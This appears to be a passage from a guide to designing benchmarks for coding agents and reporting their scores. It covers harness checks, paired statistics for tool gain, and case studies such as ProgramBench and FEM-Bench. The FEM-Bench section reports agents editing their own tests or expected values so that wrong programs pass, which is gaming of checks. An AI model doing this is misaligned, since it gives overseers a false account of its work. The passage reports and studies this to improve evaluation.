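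When reviewers find a violation, CAISI suggests discarding the run if violations are rare, or automatically scoring it as a failure if they are common. For a ranking, scoring the run as a failure is usually better, because discarding runs leaves models scored on different sets of problems. But if the prompt never stated the rule, the designer should add it to the prompt and rerun every model.

### Can anyone solve ProgramBench?

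Removing access can also make a task impossible. ProgramBench has 200 tasks, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. An agent can run the original program any number of times within the time limit, but can't inspect its machine code. To solve a task, an agent must pass all of its hidden tests, and the median task has 770.

In May 2026, none of the nine models tested solved any of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on a looser measure, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. These scores can't be used to judge models released since then.

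*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an online essay, argues that the benchmark tests for features an agent can't reasonably discover. Its example is seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. According to the essay, the documentation agents receive omits two commands used in the hidden tests, including `kfreq`. An agent could find `kfreq` by trial and error, but there are almost 12 million possible five-letter lowercase names. A model that remembered seqtk's public source code might know the command, but ProgramBench is meant to test what agents learn by running the program.

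Yang, Lieret and colleagues defend the benchmark by pointing out that the tests check only behaviour that anyone can observe by running the program. They argue that finding obscure behaviour is part of the challenge. To make the tasks solvable offline, they left out programs that need the internet, such as a chess client that connects to a website, and supplied images and other unusual files that the tests require.

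This is a good answer to complaints about difficult cases of a documented command, because an agent that knows a command exists can try it with many inputs. It doesn't work for undocumented commands, since an agent can't investigate a command it has no reason to think exists. Yang, Lieret and colleagues report that they checked all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented commands, but if the essay is right about seqtk, they missed at least one.

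A few bad tests matter a great deal when an agent has to pass every test. Suppose one test in a thousand is impossible to pass and these tests are spread at random. A task with 770 tests would then have a 54% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999^770), and no agent could solve it. Bad tests matter much less under the 95% measure, since an agent could fail 38 of the 770 tests and still qualify.

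A comment on the essay also raises the concern that the benchmark ignores many tests because the reference solution fails them. In one task, it ignored 79 tests, about 10% of the total. Yang, Lieret and colleagues remove these tests deliberately, and they are right to, because the reference solution is the original program and any test it fails must be wrong or unreliable. Still, a large number of removed tests is a reason to inspect the ones that remain. If the original program passes a test of `kfreq`, for example, the test works, but an agent may still have had no way to know about the command.

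ProgramBench also has no human score for comparison. Yang, Lieret and colleagues estimate that an average task could take a person or team days, weeks or months, whereas an agent gets six hours and up to 1,000 steps. Agents work faster than people, though, and 98.1% of runs ended because the agent chose to submit. Some agents may have stopped too soon. GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 model calls per task, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. In the EsoLang-Bench agent study, where it did very well, it had a high reasoning setting and instructions to test thoroughly, whereas ProgramBench used each developer's default settings.

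ProgramBench can still be useful for comparing how much of a program different agents recreate. But a score of zero on the strict measure is weak evidence about the limits of their ability until someone has shown that each task is solvable with the access agents get.

### Checking the shell track before the real runs

RelayBench's designer can find most of these faults in advance. The first check uses a short script that takes the model's place in the harness, with the same access. For each problem, the script writes the reference program to the required file through the shell, runs it in the Relay interpreter and submits it. If all 300 pass, the file names, software versions, time limits and grader work together.

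A second script should submit an empty program for each problem, and every submission should fail. Yang, Lieret and colleagues used a similar check to remove tests that a dummy program could pass. The designer should also check that the language guide covers every feature the tests require, because a reference program can pass while using a feature the guide omits.

Next come trial runs on about 20 practice problems that won't count towards the score. It helps to include models from several developers, and at least one weaker model, since a harness that works well for one can fail for another. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a pass rate alone can't show whether further work on an agent would let it solve more tasks. The designer therefore has to look at how each run ended. Suppose three models attempt each practice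 problem four times, with these results:

| How the run ended | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 52 | 31 | 18 |
| Submitted a wrong program | 24 | 22 | 50 |
| Reached a limit | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Crashed | 2 | 24 | 2 |

Model B's 24 crashes need attention first. Suppose its transcripts show that four came from faults in the provider's service, while the other 20 happened when the model sent two commands in one reply. The harness accepted only one command per reply, but the prompt didn't include this rule. The designer should make the harness accept both commands or return a clear error that lets the model try again, then rerun all three models. If a model keeps sending invalid commands after clear errors, counting the run as a failure is fair.

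Model C reached the 200-command limit in ten runs. The designer can raise the limit to 400 and rerun all the practice problems, as with the output limit in the single-answer track. If C's score rises substantially, the designer should raise the limit for every model or make clear that the benchmark measures what models can do within 200 commands.

Evaluators have to make this check separately for each model. Only 34 of all ProgramBench runs (1.9%) reached the six-hour limit, but 29 of them were by Claude Opus 4.6, which ran out of time on 14.5% of its tasks. Very short runs are worth reading too, in case the prompt has led a model to submit before testing its work.

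To check for leaks, the designer can have an agent search the sandbox for answers instead of solving the problems. The designer should also try to reach an outside website, both from the sandbox and through any search tool the provider offers. During the real runs, the harness can check for hidden tests and reference programs before each attempt and stop if it finds any, as Yang, Yu and Desell's harness does for their computing tasks.

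After the last repair, the designer should run both scripts again, because closing a leak may also have removed a file that a correct program needs.

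## Measuring how much the tools add

A model's tool gain is its score with tools minus its score without them on the same problems. If it solves 49 of 100 problems with a single answer to each and 67 with tools, its tool gain is 18 percentage points. The gain can be negative, as it was for Kimi K2.5 on the Verilog problems.

Measuring the gain from tools requires a paired design, in which the same model attempts every problem several times with the tools and several times without them. The reasoning setting, language guide and grader also stay the same. Mixing runs with and without the tools, rather than finishing one set first, keeps a change in the provider's service from being mistaken for an effect of the tools.

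The runs with and without tools may still differ from what the designer intended. *SkillsBench* (2026), for example, measures how much coding agents gain from skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when needed. It describes running 87 tasks three times each with and without skills, always in a fresh sandbox. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, checked the benchmark's source code and found that the skill folders for four tasks held only placeholders. One harness had also added 48 built-in skills in most runs.

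RelayBench's two tracks differ in more than the interpreter, so a designer who wants to know what the interpreter alone contributes needs conditions in between:

| Condition | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| One reply | Nothing; this is the starting point |
| Several replies, with the shell track's token budget | Room to draft and reread |
| The same, with a Relay interpreter | Execution feedback |
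| The full shell | Files, Python and generators |

The interpreter's contribution is the third score minus the second. A designer who can run only the first and last conditions can still report the difference between their scores, as long as he or she attributes it to the whole shell set-up.

### Problems won and lost

Suppose a model attempts 100 Relay problems once in each condition:

| | Solved with tools | Not solved with tools | Total |
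|---|---|---|---|
| **Solved without tools** | 42 | 7 | 49 |
| **Not solved without tools** | 25 | 26 | 51 |
| **Total** | 67 | 33 | 100 |

With tools, the model solved 25 problems that it failed without them, and failed 7 that it solved without them, which gives the gain of 18 points. The other 68 had the same result both times. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) points out in explaining McNemar's test, such pairs carry no information about a difference, so the test uses only the 32 problems that changed. If tools made no difference, each of these would be as likely to change in one direction as the other, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 7 would come up in only about two of every 1,000 sets of 32 tosses.

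For a confidence interval, *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the standard error of the gain. With w problems won, l lost and n in total, it is

SE = √(w + l − (w − l)² / n) / n

Here the standard error is √(32 − 18²/100) / 100, or 5.4 points, so the 95% interval runs from 7.5 to 28.5 points. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two scores as coming from different sets of problems would widen the interval to roughly 5 to 31 points.

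The results should also include the number of problems lost. A model that won 18 problems and lost none would have the same gain, but its users would have less reason to worry about turning the tools on. The seven losses are a good place to start reading transcripts, since a harness fault may have caused some of them.

Other losses will be due to chance. If a model solves a problem half the time with or without tools, and gets one attempt in each condition, it will succeed without the tools and fail with them a quarter of the time. Scores fell on some SkillsBench tasks when agents had skills, and later researchers began filtering out skills on that basis. When Zhang and Long reanalysed 7,554 public attempts, they found no statistically significant loss on any task after correcting for testing many tasks at once. The skills may still have done harm on a few tasks, but the raw losses aren't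 good evidence of it.

### Repeated attempts and related problems

When there are several attempts per condition, the designer calculates each problem's pass rate in both conditions and subtracts one from the other. If a model passes a problem once in four attempts without tools and three times in four with them, the difference for that problem is 0.5. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends basing the standard error on these differences. Writing d_i for the difference on problem i,

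gain = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_n) / n

SE = √( sum of (d_i − gain)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Four answers to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so treating 400 answers to 100 problems as answers to 400 problems would make the confidence interval too narrow.

Pairing and repetition together let an evaluator detect smaller differences between models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the smallest significant difference between two typical models that each solve about half of HumanEval's 164 problems. The estimate is 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2–4 points when the evaluator also averages over many attempts.

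Comparing agents can take many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) examined 584 runs of coding agents and found that results varied more between repeated runs of the same agent and model than between different pairings of agent and model. Telling the agents apart reliably would have taken tens to more than a hundred runs of each.

Related problems also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. If RelayBench had ten versions of one conveyor-belt problem, a tool that helped with one would probably help with them all, so they shouldn't count as ten independent tests.

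The designer also has to decide which problems the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all the similar questions it might have contained. The intervals above are for the broader claim, so they account for chance in which problems the designer wrote. A claim about these 100 problems alone has a narrower interval. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set of questions.

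### Gains near 0% and 100%

A gain of ten points can mean very different things depending on where the model started:

| Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 10 | 10% |
| 45% | 55% | 10 | 18% |
| 88% | 98% | 10 | 83% |

The last column is the normalised gain, which *SkillsBench* reports beside the gain in points:

normalised gain = (score with tools − score without) / (100 − score without)

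Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain allows for the fact that a model starting at 88% can't gain more than 12 points. But the result becomes erratic when the starting score is close to 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% counts as a gain of 50%, even if it came from one problem in 100, and a fall from 98% to 94% counts as a loss of 200%.

Neither measure is very useful when a model's score without tools is near zero. GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80 Brainfuck problems without tools and 79 with them, so its gain of 77 is almost the same as its score with tools and adds little information. If a model solves nothing without tools, the comparison also can't show whether tools make it fail problems it would otherwise solve.

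Grading can change which models seem to gain most. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), another test of skills, every model gained 5.1 to 7.4 points under loose scoring. Under strict scoring, the gains were 5.8 to 19.2 points, and models that scored higher without skills gained much more. It is safest to publish both scores and the numbers of problems won and lost beside any gain, and to choose problems on which most models score well away from 0% and 100%.

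### Seventeen engineering tasks

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) compared single answers with agents on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. The study extends FEM-Bench, an earlier set of simpler tasks. Each prompt describes a Python function in detail, and the grader compares the results of the model's function with those of a reference program.

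Fifteen models made five single-pass attempts at every task. Their average pass rates ranged from 32.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 87.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Six of the models also made five attempts in each of two harnesses, SimpleAgent and OpenHands. SimpleAgent only lets a model run Python and submit. OpenHands is open source and has a shell, a file editor, a browser and planning tools. Each cell in the table gives the single-pass, SimpleAgent and OpenHands percentages, in that order.

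| Model | Average pass rate | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 / 85.9 / 84.7 | 90.6 / 96.5 / 91.2 | 65.9 / 77.1 / 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 / 75.3 / 82.4 | 84.1 / 85.3 / 88.2 | 52.4 / 64.1 / 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 / 57.6 / 56.5 | 70.6 / 80.6 / 76.5 | 38.8 / 38.2 / 37.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4 / 72.9 / 52.9 | 81.8 / 85.3 / 72.9 | 42.9 / 57.1 / 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6 / 60.0 / 57.6 | 71.2 / 78.2 / 71.2 | 42.9 / 41.2 / 42.9 |
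| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 / 65.9 / 44.7 | 49.4 / 80.0 / 67.6 | 14.1 / 53.5 / 27.1 |

SimpleAgent raised every model's average pass rate, by between 2.4 points for GLM-5.2 and 33 points for DeepSeek. With OpenHands, Kimi's average fell by 9.5 points and GLM's didn't change. The size and direction of the effect also depend on the measure used. SimpleAgent raised Luna's pass@3 by ten points but slightly lowered its pass^3, so Luna solved more tasks at least once in three attempts without becoming more reliable.

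Seventeen tasks are too few to measure a modest gain. Opus's average pass rate rose by 7 points with SimpleAgent, but the paired formula, applied to its results on each task, gives a 95% interval of about −4 to 18 points. For DeepSeek the interval is 18 to 47 points, so its gain is almost certainly real. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the 17 tasks include several versions of the same problem with different amounts of helper code.

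Most of the improvement came on tasks that a model could already solve some of the time. Six models and 17 tasks make 102 combinations. With SimpleAgent, the number of successes rose from zero in 10 of these and from above zero in 31. It fell in 12, once to zero. With OpenHands, it rose in 31 combinations and fell in 18, five times to zero.

Some of the smaller falls must be due to chance. If a model's true success rate on a task stays at 60%, a second set of five attempts will have fewer successes than the first about 37% of the time. Chance alone would produce a fall from five successes to none in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons, but this happened twice with OpenHands. Kimi used up its two-million-token budget in all five attempts at one task and never submitted a program. Luna finished all five attempts at another task but submitted a wrong program each time.

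Of the 510 OpenHands runs, 83 ran out of tokens or time, compared with 9 of the 510 SimpleAgent runs. Kimi's low OpenHands score in particular is partly due to these limits.

### What the two harnesses did differently

SimpleAgent had no internet access, but OpenHands did. Agents used the browser in 30 of the 510 OpenHands runs, and some also downloaded files through the shell, including from FEM-Bench's public repository. That repository held tasks from the earlier study, not the ones used in this test, but an agent could have found useful code there.

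OpenHands also kept an agent's files from one step to the next, while SimpleAgent discarded them after each execution. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass^3 was eight points higher with OpenHands, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Hamdi and colleagues accept that comparing the harnesses doesn't isolate the effects of individual design choices.

The comparison with single answers is also imperfect, because Opus could write up to 128,000 tokens in its single answer but only 30,000 in each reply as an agent, although it could send many replies. The study therefore measures what each harness as a whole added to a model. To find out what running code added, the researchers would have needed a version of SimpleAgent that allowed several replies but had no interpreter.

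### Why agents submit wrong programs after testing them

An agent can learn what a program does by running it, but it still has to know what the program should do and think of inputs that would reveal a mistake. Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 runs in which an agent finished and submitted a program that failed the grader. In every run, the agent had tested its work in some way.

The most common weakness, in 73.1% of the runs, was poor test coverage. For example, an agent that tests its vowel counter only on short words will never find the bug with two-digit counts. In one FEM-Bench run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to calculate vibrations in solid objects and tested it only on a perfect cube. The program passed those tests but failed on a distorted shape.

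In 70.3% of the runs, the agent relied on checks that were too general, like checking that the vowel counter prints a number but not that the number is right. On the same vibration task, GLM-5.2 confirmed that a table of stiffness values was symmetrical, as it should be, but many wrong programs would also pass that check.

The third weakness, which affected 28.5% of the runs, was that the program and its tests shared the same mistake. More testing doesn't help with this. If an agent wrongly treats "y" as a vowel, its program will count two vowels in "happy" and its test will expect two. Similarly, Kimi K3 misread the definition of a material property and used the wrong meaning in both its program and its expected results, so its own tests passed but four of the grader's five checks failed.

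Less often, in 12.0% of the runs, the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, instead of fixing the program. Kimi once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that reproduced its own wrong answer. In another 6.0% (15 runs), the agent edited a program after testing it and submitted the untested version. All but one of these runs used SimpleAgent, which accepts a submission only if the latest execution finished without an error but doesn't check that the submitted program is the one that ran.

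The last weakness, in 4.4% of the runs, was a test too lenient to catch a serious error. Luna allowed a margin of error larger than the movement it was measuring, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

Faulty tests can also make a program worse. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's tests can reveal unusual cases but can misdirect repairs when they expect the wrong result. For example, an agent with a correct vowel counter and a test that expects two vowels in "happy" may well break the counter to pass the test.

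These percentages describe only failed runs. Agents that submitted correct programs may have tested just as narrowly and been lucky, so the figures don't show how much the score would rise with better testing. The labels are also approximate. Three language models labeled the runs using the reference program and grading results. They agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth model decided the rest.

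### Giving the tests to a second agent

Hamdi and colleagues then tried assigning programming and testing to separate agents. The first agent wrote the program. The second wrote tests from the task description and could run the program, but couldn't read its source code or the first agent's reasoning. It told the first agent what had gone wrong, kept its tests for the next version, and decided when to submit.

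When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, pass@3 was 97.6% and pass^3 was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. The single-pass pass^3 was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable. All six wrong submissions were on two tasks with the same unusual type of plate element. The 15 models had solved one of these tasks in only 4 of 75 single-pass attempts.

A run with the roles reversed shows how a tester can help. Fable's first program for a stretched rubber-like material matched a textbook solution almost exactly, but Astra found errors when it tried other shapes and loads. After Fable corrected one calculation, Astra tested moving the whole object sideways without stretching it, and the program put a point in the middle in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a second error, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and then the grader's.

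Swapping the roles produced a much smaller gain overall. Fable's average pass rate rose from 87.1% in a single pass to 88.2% with Astra testing. Its pass@3 fell from 93.5% to 91.8%, but its pass^3 rose by about five points. With five attempts at each of 17 tasks, some of the difference between the two pairings may be chance.

Neither model ran alone in SimpleAgent, so the improvement could have come from the independent tests, from a second strong model, or from being able to run code. A fairer comparison would give Astra the same total budget in each of three set-ups: alone with an interpreter, with a second copy of itself as the tester, and with Fable as the tester.

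### Search tools for small and large models

Tools may help weaker models more, since those models have more room to improve. The FEM-Bench results are mixed. DeepSeek had the lowest single-pass score of the six models and gained the most with SimpleAgent, but GLM had the third-lowest score and gained the least.

In *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, Bellam (2026) tested nine open-weight models of different sizes. Each model read a bug report and, without fixing the bug, had to name the functions a programmer would need to change. In the basic condition, it could search the code for exact text and read files. In other conditions, it could also search by meaning, use a map of how pieces of code are connected, or do both. The models attempted 500 SWE-bench problems five times in each condition.

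The study was pre-registered. Bellam fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests in late October 2026, before running any of the 500 problems, and registered them publicly on November 3, after the main runs had finished but before reading their output. Committing to the hypotheses and tests in advance makes it much harder to run many comparisons and report only the ones that worked.

With both extra tools, Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), gained 10.1 points from a score of 11.4%, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 12.6. Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large, gained 2.6 points from 28.9%, with an interval of 0.7 to 4.5. The larger model's gain narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance, which was stricter because it was one of Bellam's 27 planned tests. The planned comparison between the two smaller Qwen models and the largest one met its threshold,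 with a gap of 6.3 points.

Bellam also included a placebo condition in which the extra tools looked the same but returned random pieces of code from the same project. For most models this was no better than the basic search, so the benefit of the real tools came from the information they returned. Two small models did worse with the placebo than without it, by 2.0 and 4.4 points. RelayBench could include a similar placebo, an interpreter that confirms only that it has received a program. If scores rose as much as with a working interpreter, the gain would have come from the extra rounds of drafting.

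The gain shrank with size mainly because the larger model needed less help. The basic search alone gave Qwen3-32B all the relevant code in 63% of its attempts, compared with 37% for Qwen3-4B. The extra tools raised these figures to 70% and 61%. In a follow-up experiment, Bellam placed the correct functions directly in the search results. Bellam estimated that the 32B model used them in 40% of the cases where it wouldn't otherwise have had them, and the 4B model in 24%. The smaller model gained more from the tools even though it was worse at using what they found.

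Tools didn't let the small model replace the large one. On a larger set of 1,250 problems, Qwen3-4B with the extra tools scored 4.6 points below Qwen3-32B without them, and the interval was too wide to rule out a gap of more than five points, the limit Bellam had set in advance. The result also depended on the prompt, since the two models scored almost the same with one alternative wording.

The link between model size and gain may not hold elsewhere. When Bellam replaced the basic search with a restricted shell, Qwen3-32B found less of the relevant code without the extra tools. Adding them raised its score by 10.2 points, close to the smaller model's 12.8. Switching on reasoning roughly halved the 4B model's gain. None of the models had more than 33 billion parameters, and finding the right function is only the first step in fixing a bug. On Brainfuck, where the agent had to build its own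 generator, the stronger model gained far more. Weak models may benefit most from tools that supply missing information, but strong models may have the advantage when a tool takes skill to use.

### A testing tool that raised the cost

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, July 2026) tests whether a browser helps an agent that can already run code. Agents built the same web application, a shared board where team members post and move cards, 90 times in total. Some agents could use Playwright, a tool that opens the application in a browser and clicks through it. A person then graded each result on 14 features, for up to 42 points.

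Claude Opus 4.7 built the application six times with the tool and six times without it at each of two reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Median cost without and with the tool | Median score without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| High | $3.06 and $4.34 (up 42%) | 41 and 41.5 |
| xHigh | $3.33 and $5.59 (up 68%) | 42 and 42 |

The evidence that cost rose is convincing for this task, because the usage records show what the extra money was spent on. Each screenshot and click lengthened the session record, which the model had to reread at every step. The median amount of stored text it reread rose from 2.3 million tokens to 5.3 million at the lower setting and 7.0 million at the higher one.

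The scores are much weaker evidence that the tool doesn't help. At the higher setting, all six runs without the tool got full marks, so it couldn't improve them. At the lower setting, two of six runs were perfect on the first try without the tool, and three of six with it. A comparison this small would miss even a large benefit.

The tool was also a poor match for the mistakes the agents made. The most common fault was in packaging the application to run on another machine, which failed on the first try in 44% of all 90 runs, and a browser can't reveal that kind of fault. There is also no sign that the tool caught the faults a browser could reveal. In an earlier comparison with Opus 4.6, those appeared in three of seven runs with the tool and one of seven without it.

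Mehta describes the study as observational because the runs weren't assigned to conditions at random. If the runs with the tool happened on different days from those without it, a change in the provider's service could have affected the comparison. The study also used only one application, and only one person graded how well it worked. Because every agent could already run commands, the study doesn't measure how agents would do without tools.

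A stronger test would use perhaps 30 different applications, chosen so that agents without the browser get about half of them right and make many mistakes visible on the screen. The designer would run each application several times with the browser and several times without it, in random order, and the graders wouldn't know which agents had the browser.

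## Reporting the scores and checking other people's comparisons

Readers often see a score without the conditions that produced it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% on these games for the new model and 7.8% for an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the benchmark's standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the two numbers without this caveat.

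The benchmark's organizers ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. In the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects, it scored 62.7% for $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. The matched comparison is therefore 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI had good reason to expect this gap between harnesses, because its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of the same two settings on Sol in July.

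### What belongs beside a score

The table gives a complete entry for an invented model A in each RelayBench track. The designer can copy most of the lines straight from the track specification.

| Item | Single-answer track | Shared-shell track |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 46.0% (average pass@1) | 71.5% (average pass@1); pass^4 is 55.0% |
| 95% interval for the average | 41.1% to 50.9% | 67.3% to 75.7% |
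| Model | Model A, release of October 14, 2026; no fallback model | The same |
| Reasoning setting | Highest | Highest |
| Harness | relay-once 1.0 | relay-shell 1.0 |
| Tools | None | Linux shell, Python, Relay interpreter |
| Internet access | None | None |
| Feedback | None | Output of the model's own commands |
| Graded submissions | One | One |
| Budget per attempt | 64,000 output tokens | 2 million tokens, 200 commands, 60 seconds per command |
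| Attempts | Four at each of 300 problems | The same |
| Attempts that reached a limit | 36 of 1,200 | 48 of 1,200 |
| Average cost per attempt | $0.23 | $0.94 |
| Dates of the runs | November 9–12, 2026 | The same |

The tools added 25.5 points. The designer should publish the results for each problem as well, because readers need them to work out an interval for that gain. In their comments on NIST's draft guidance, researchers at Princeton University also ask for the transcripts and the variation between runs on each task. They warn against treating a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably.

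The line for the model can be hard to fill in, because a second model may have produced some of the answers. When the safety filter of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, the request sometimes goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, according to Digital Applied's (2026) account of Anthropic's documentation. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators counted the older model's answers, and dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Evaluators can also leave out the affected tasks. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it noted that Fable's results excluded nine such tasks, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra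 and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

A short label can cover most of this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, labels the model on its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)". The words in brackets give the reasoning setting and how refusals are handled. Beside the score, the page lists an average cost of $26.54 and an average time of 44.1 minutes per task.

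Labels can also be wrong. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. The company corrected the model's name on figures in three sections, changed one reasoning setting from "max effort" to "high", and listed both corrections at the front of the document. A benchmark should keep a similar list so that anyone who quoted an old entry can see what changed.

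### A leaderboard with costs and harnesses

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists the harness and the cost in the same row as the score. Its page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random subset of 50 SWE-bench Verified problems, also lists the reasoning setting, the number of runs and a link to the transcripts. It marks results that the Princeton team has reproduced. The listed models date from 2025, but the layout is still worth copying.

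OpenAI's o4-mini, at its low reasoning setting, appears twice because it was run in two harnesses. It solved 54% of the problems for $259.20 in one and 6% for $87.03 in the other. A table with one row per model would have to drop one of these results or average them into 30%, a score the model got in neither harness. The cost column is just as useful, since it shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 72%, at about $12.90 per solved problem, while Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 24% at about $0.39 each. The costs ignore discounts for repeated text, so they are too high for harnesses that use those discounts.

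The leaderboard reports uncertainty less well. Nearly every entry has only one run and therefore no interval. Where there are two runs, the "confidence interval" is just the lower and the higher score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68% in two runs of the same set-up, a difference of seven problems. Many neighboring entries differ by much less than that, so their order means little.

### Evaluation Cards and the missing details

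In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to collect this kind of information for published results in general. Their system combines descriptions of benchmarks, records of test runs and data about models. It files every score under a family, a composite index if there is one, a benchmark, a subset and a metric. Readers can then trace a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the subset and scoring rule behind it. The team chose the fields after reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about what they needed.

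For each result, the system checks whether someone else has enough information to rerun the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. To compare scores, it looks for two or more reports of the same model on the same benchmark and metric. If the scores differ by more than 5%, it flags them and lists the settings that differed, such as the temperature.

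This is a useful signal to look closer, but a poor test of whether two scores are comparable. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for sampling error. Repeated runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to six points, so chance alone could raise the flag. Scores from different tests can also match and raise no flag, as when one developer reports 97% for a model with a shell and another reports 97% for a model without one.

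The team applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The maximum length of a reply was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. Every result on an agent benchmark lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Several organizations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of them.

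Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. These figures probably overstate how much developers and benchmark teams leave out, because software that gathers results from leaderboards and data files can easily miss settings published elsewhere. For example, the SWE-bench team published its step and dollar limits in a 2025 blog post, and OpenAI's launch pages put some limits in footnotes. For someone comparing thousands of scores, a setting the software misses is about as unhelpful as one that was never published, so RelayBench should publish each entry as a data file with named fields as well as in a table.

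### How developers label tool use

In early 2025, people were already comparing systems that could search the web and run Python with models that could do neither. The obvious remedy was to give the models without tools the same tools and test them again. When it could run Python, o3-mini, an ordinary reasoning model, reached 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. This result counts against the defense that the other models wouldn't benefit from tools because they had no training as agents.

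By the end of that year, some developers were stating the condition in the row itself. The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2* reports that OpenAI listed GPT-5.2 at 100% on the AIME mathematics competition with no tools, while Google listed Gemini 3 Pro at 95% with no tools and 100% with code execution. Someone who took the higher figure from each table would see a tie, but the labels let readers compare the two no-tools scores, 100% and 95%.

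Reporting practice in late 2026 is uneven. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra labels one row "no tools" and another "w/ tools", but has no such label for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, or for FrontierMath. The coding rows don't name a harness. Footnotes supply some of the missing conditions, including a 300-turn limit on one security test that held Sol to 5.5%. OpenAI adds that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Another footnote gives the extra instructions GPT-6 Astra received on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, to follow a project's conventions and avoid needless test files.

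All the scores in that table are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any reasoning setting. This favors a model that is tested at more settings. If a model's true score is 60% at each of five settings, and each measurement has an independent standard error of two points, the best of the five will average about 62.3%. Such a score is also hard to match with a price, since the best setting can differ from row to row.

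When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it reported scores both with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. In a copy of its table on claudefa.st, Fable 5.1 scores 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, and Claude Opus 5 scores 56.6% and 63.6%. Tools therefore added 4.1 points for Fable 5.1 and 7.0 for Opus 5. OpenAI's table gives only scores with tools, including 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5 leads Astra by 6.4 points when both use tools, but a reader who compared Astra's score with Opus 5's score without tools would think the two models were about equal.

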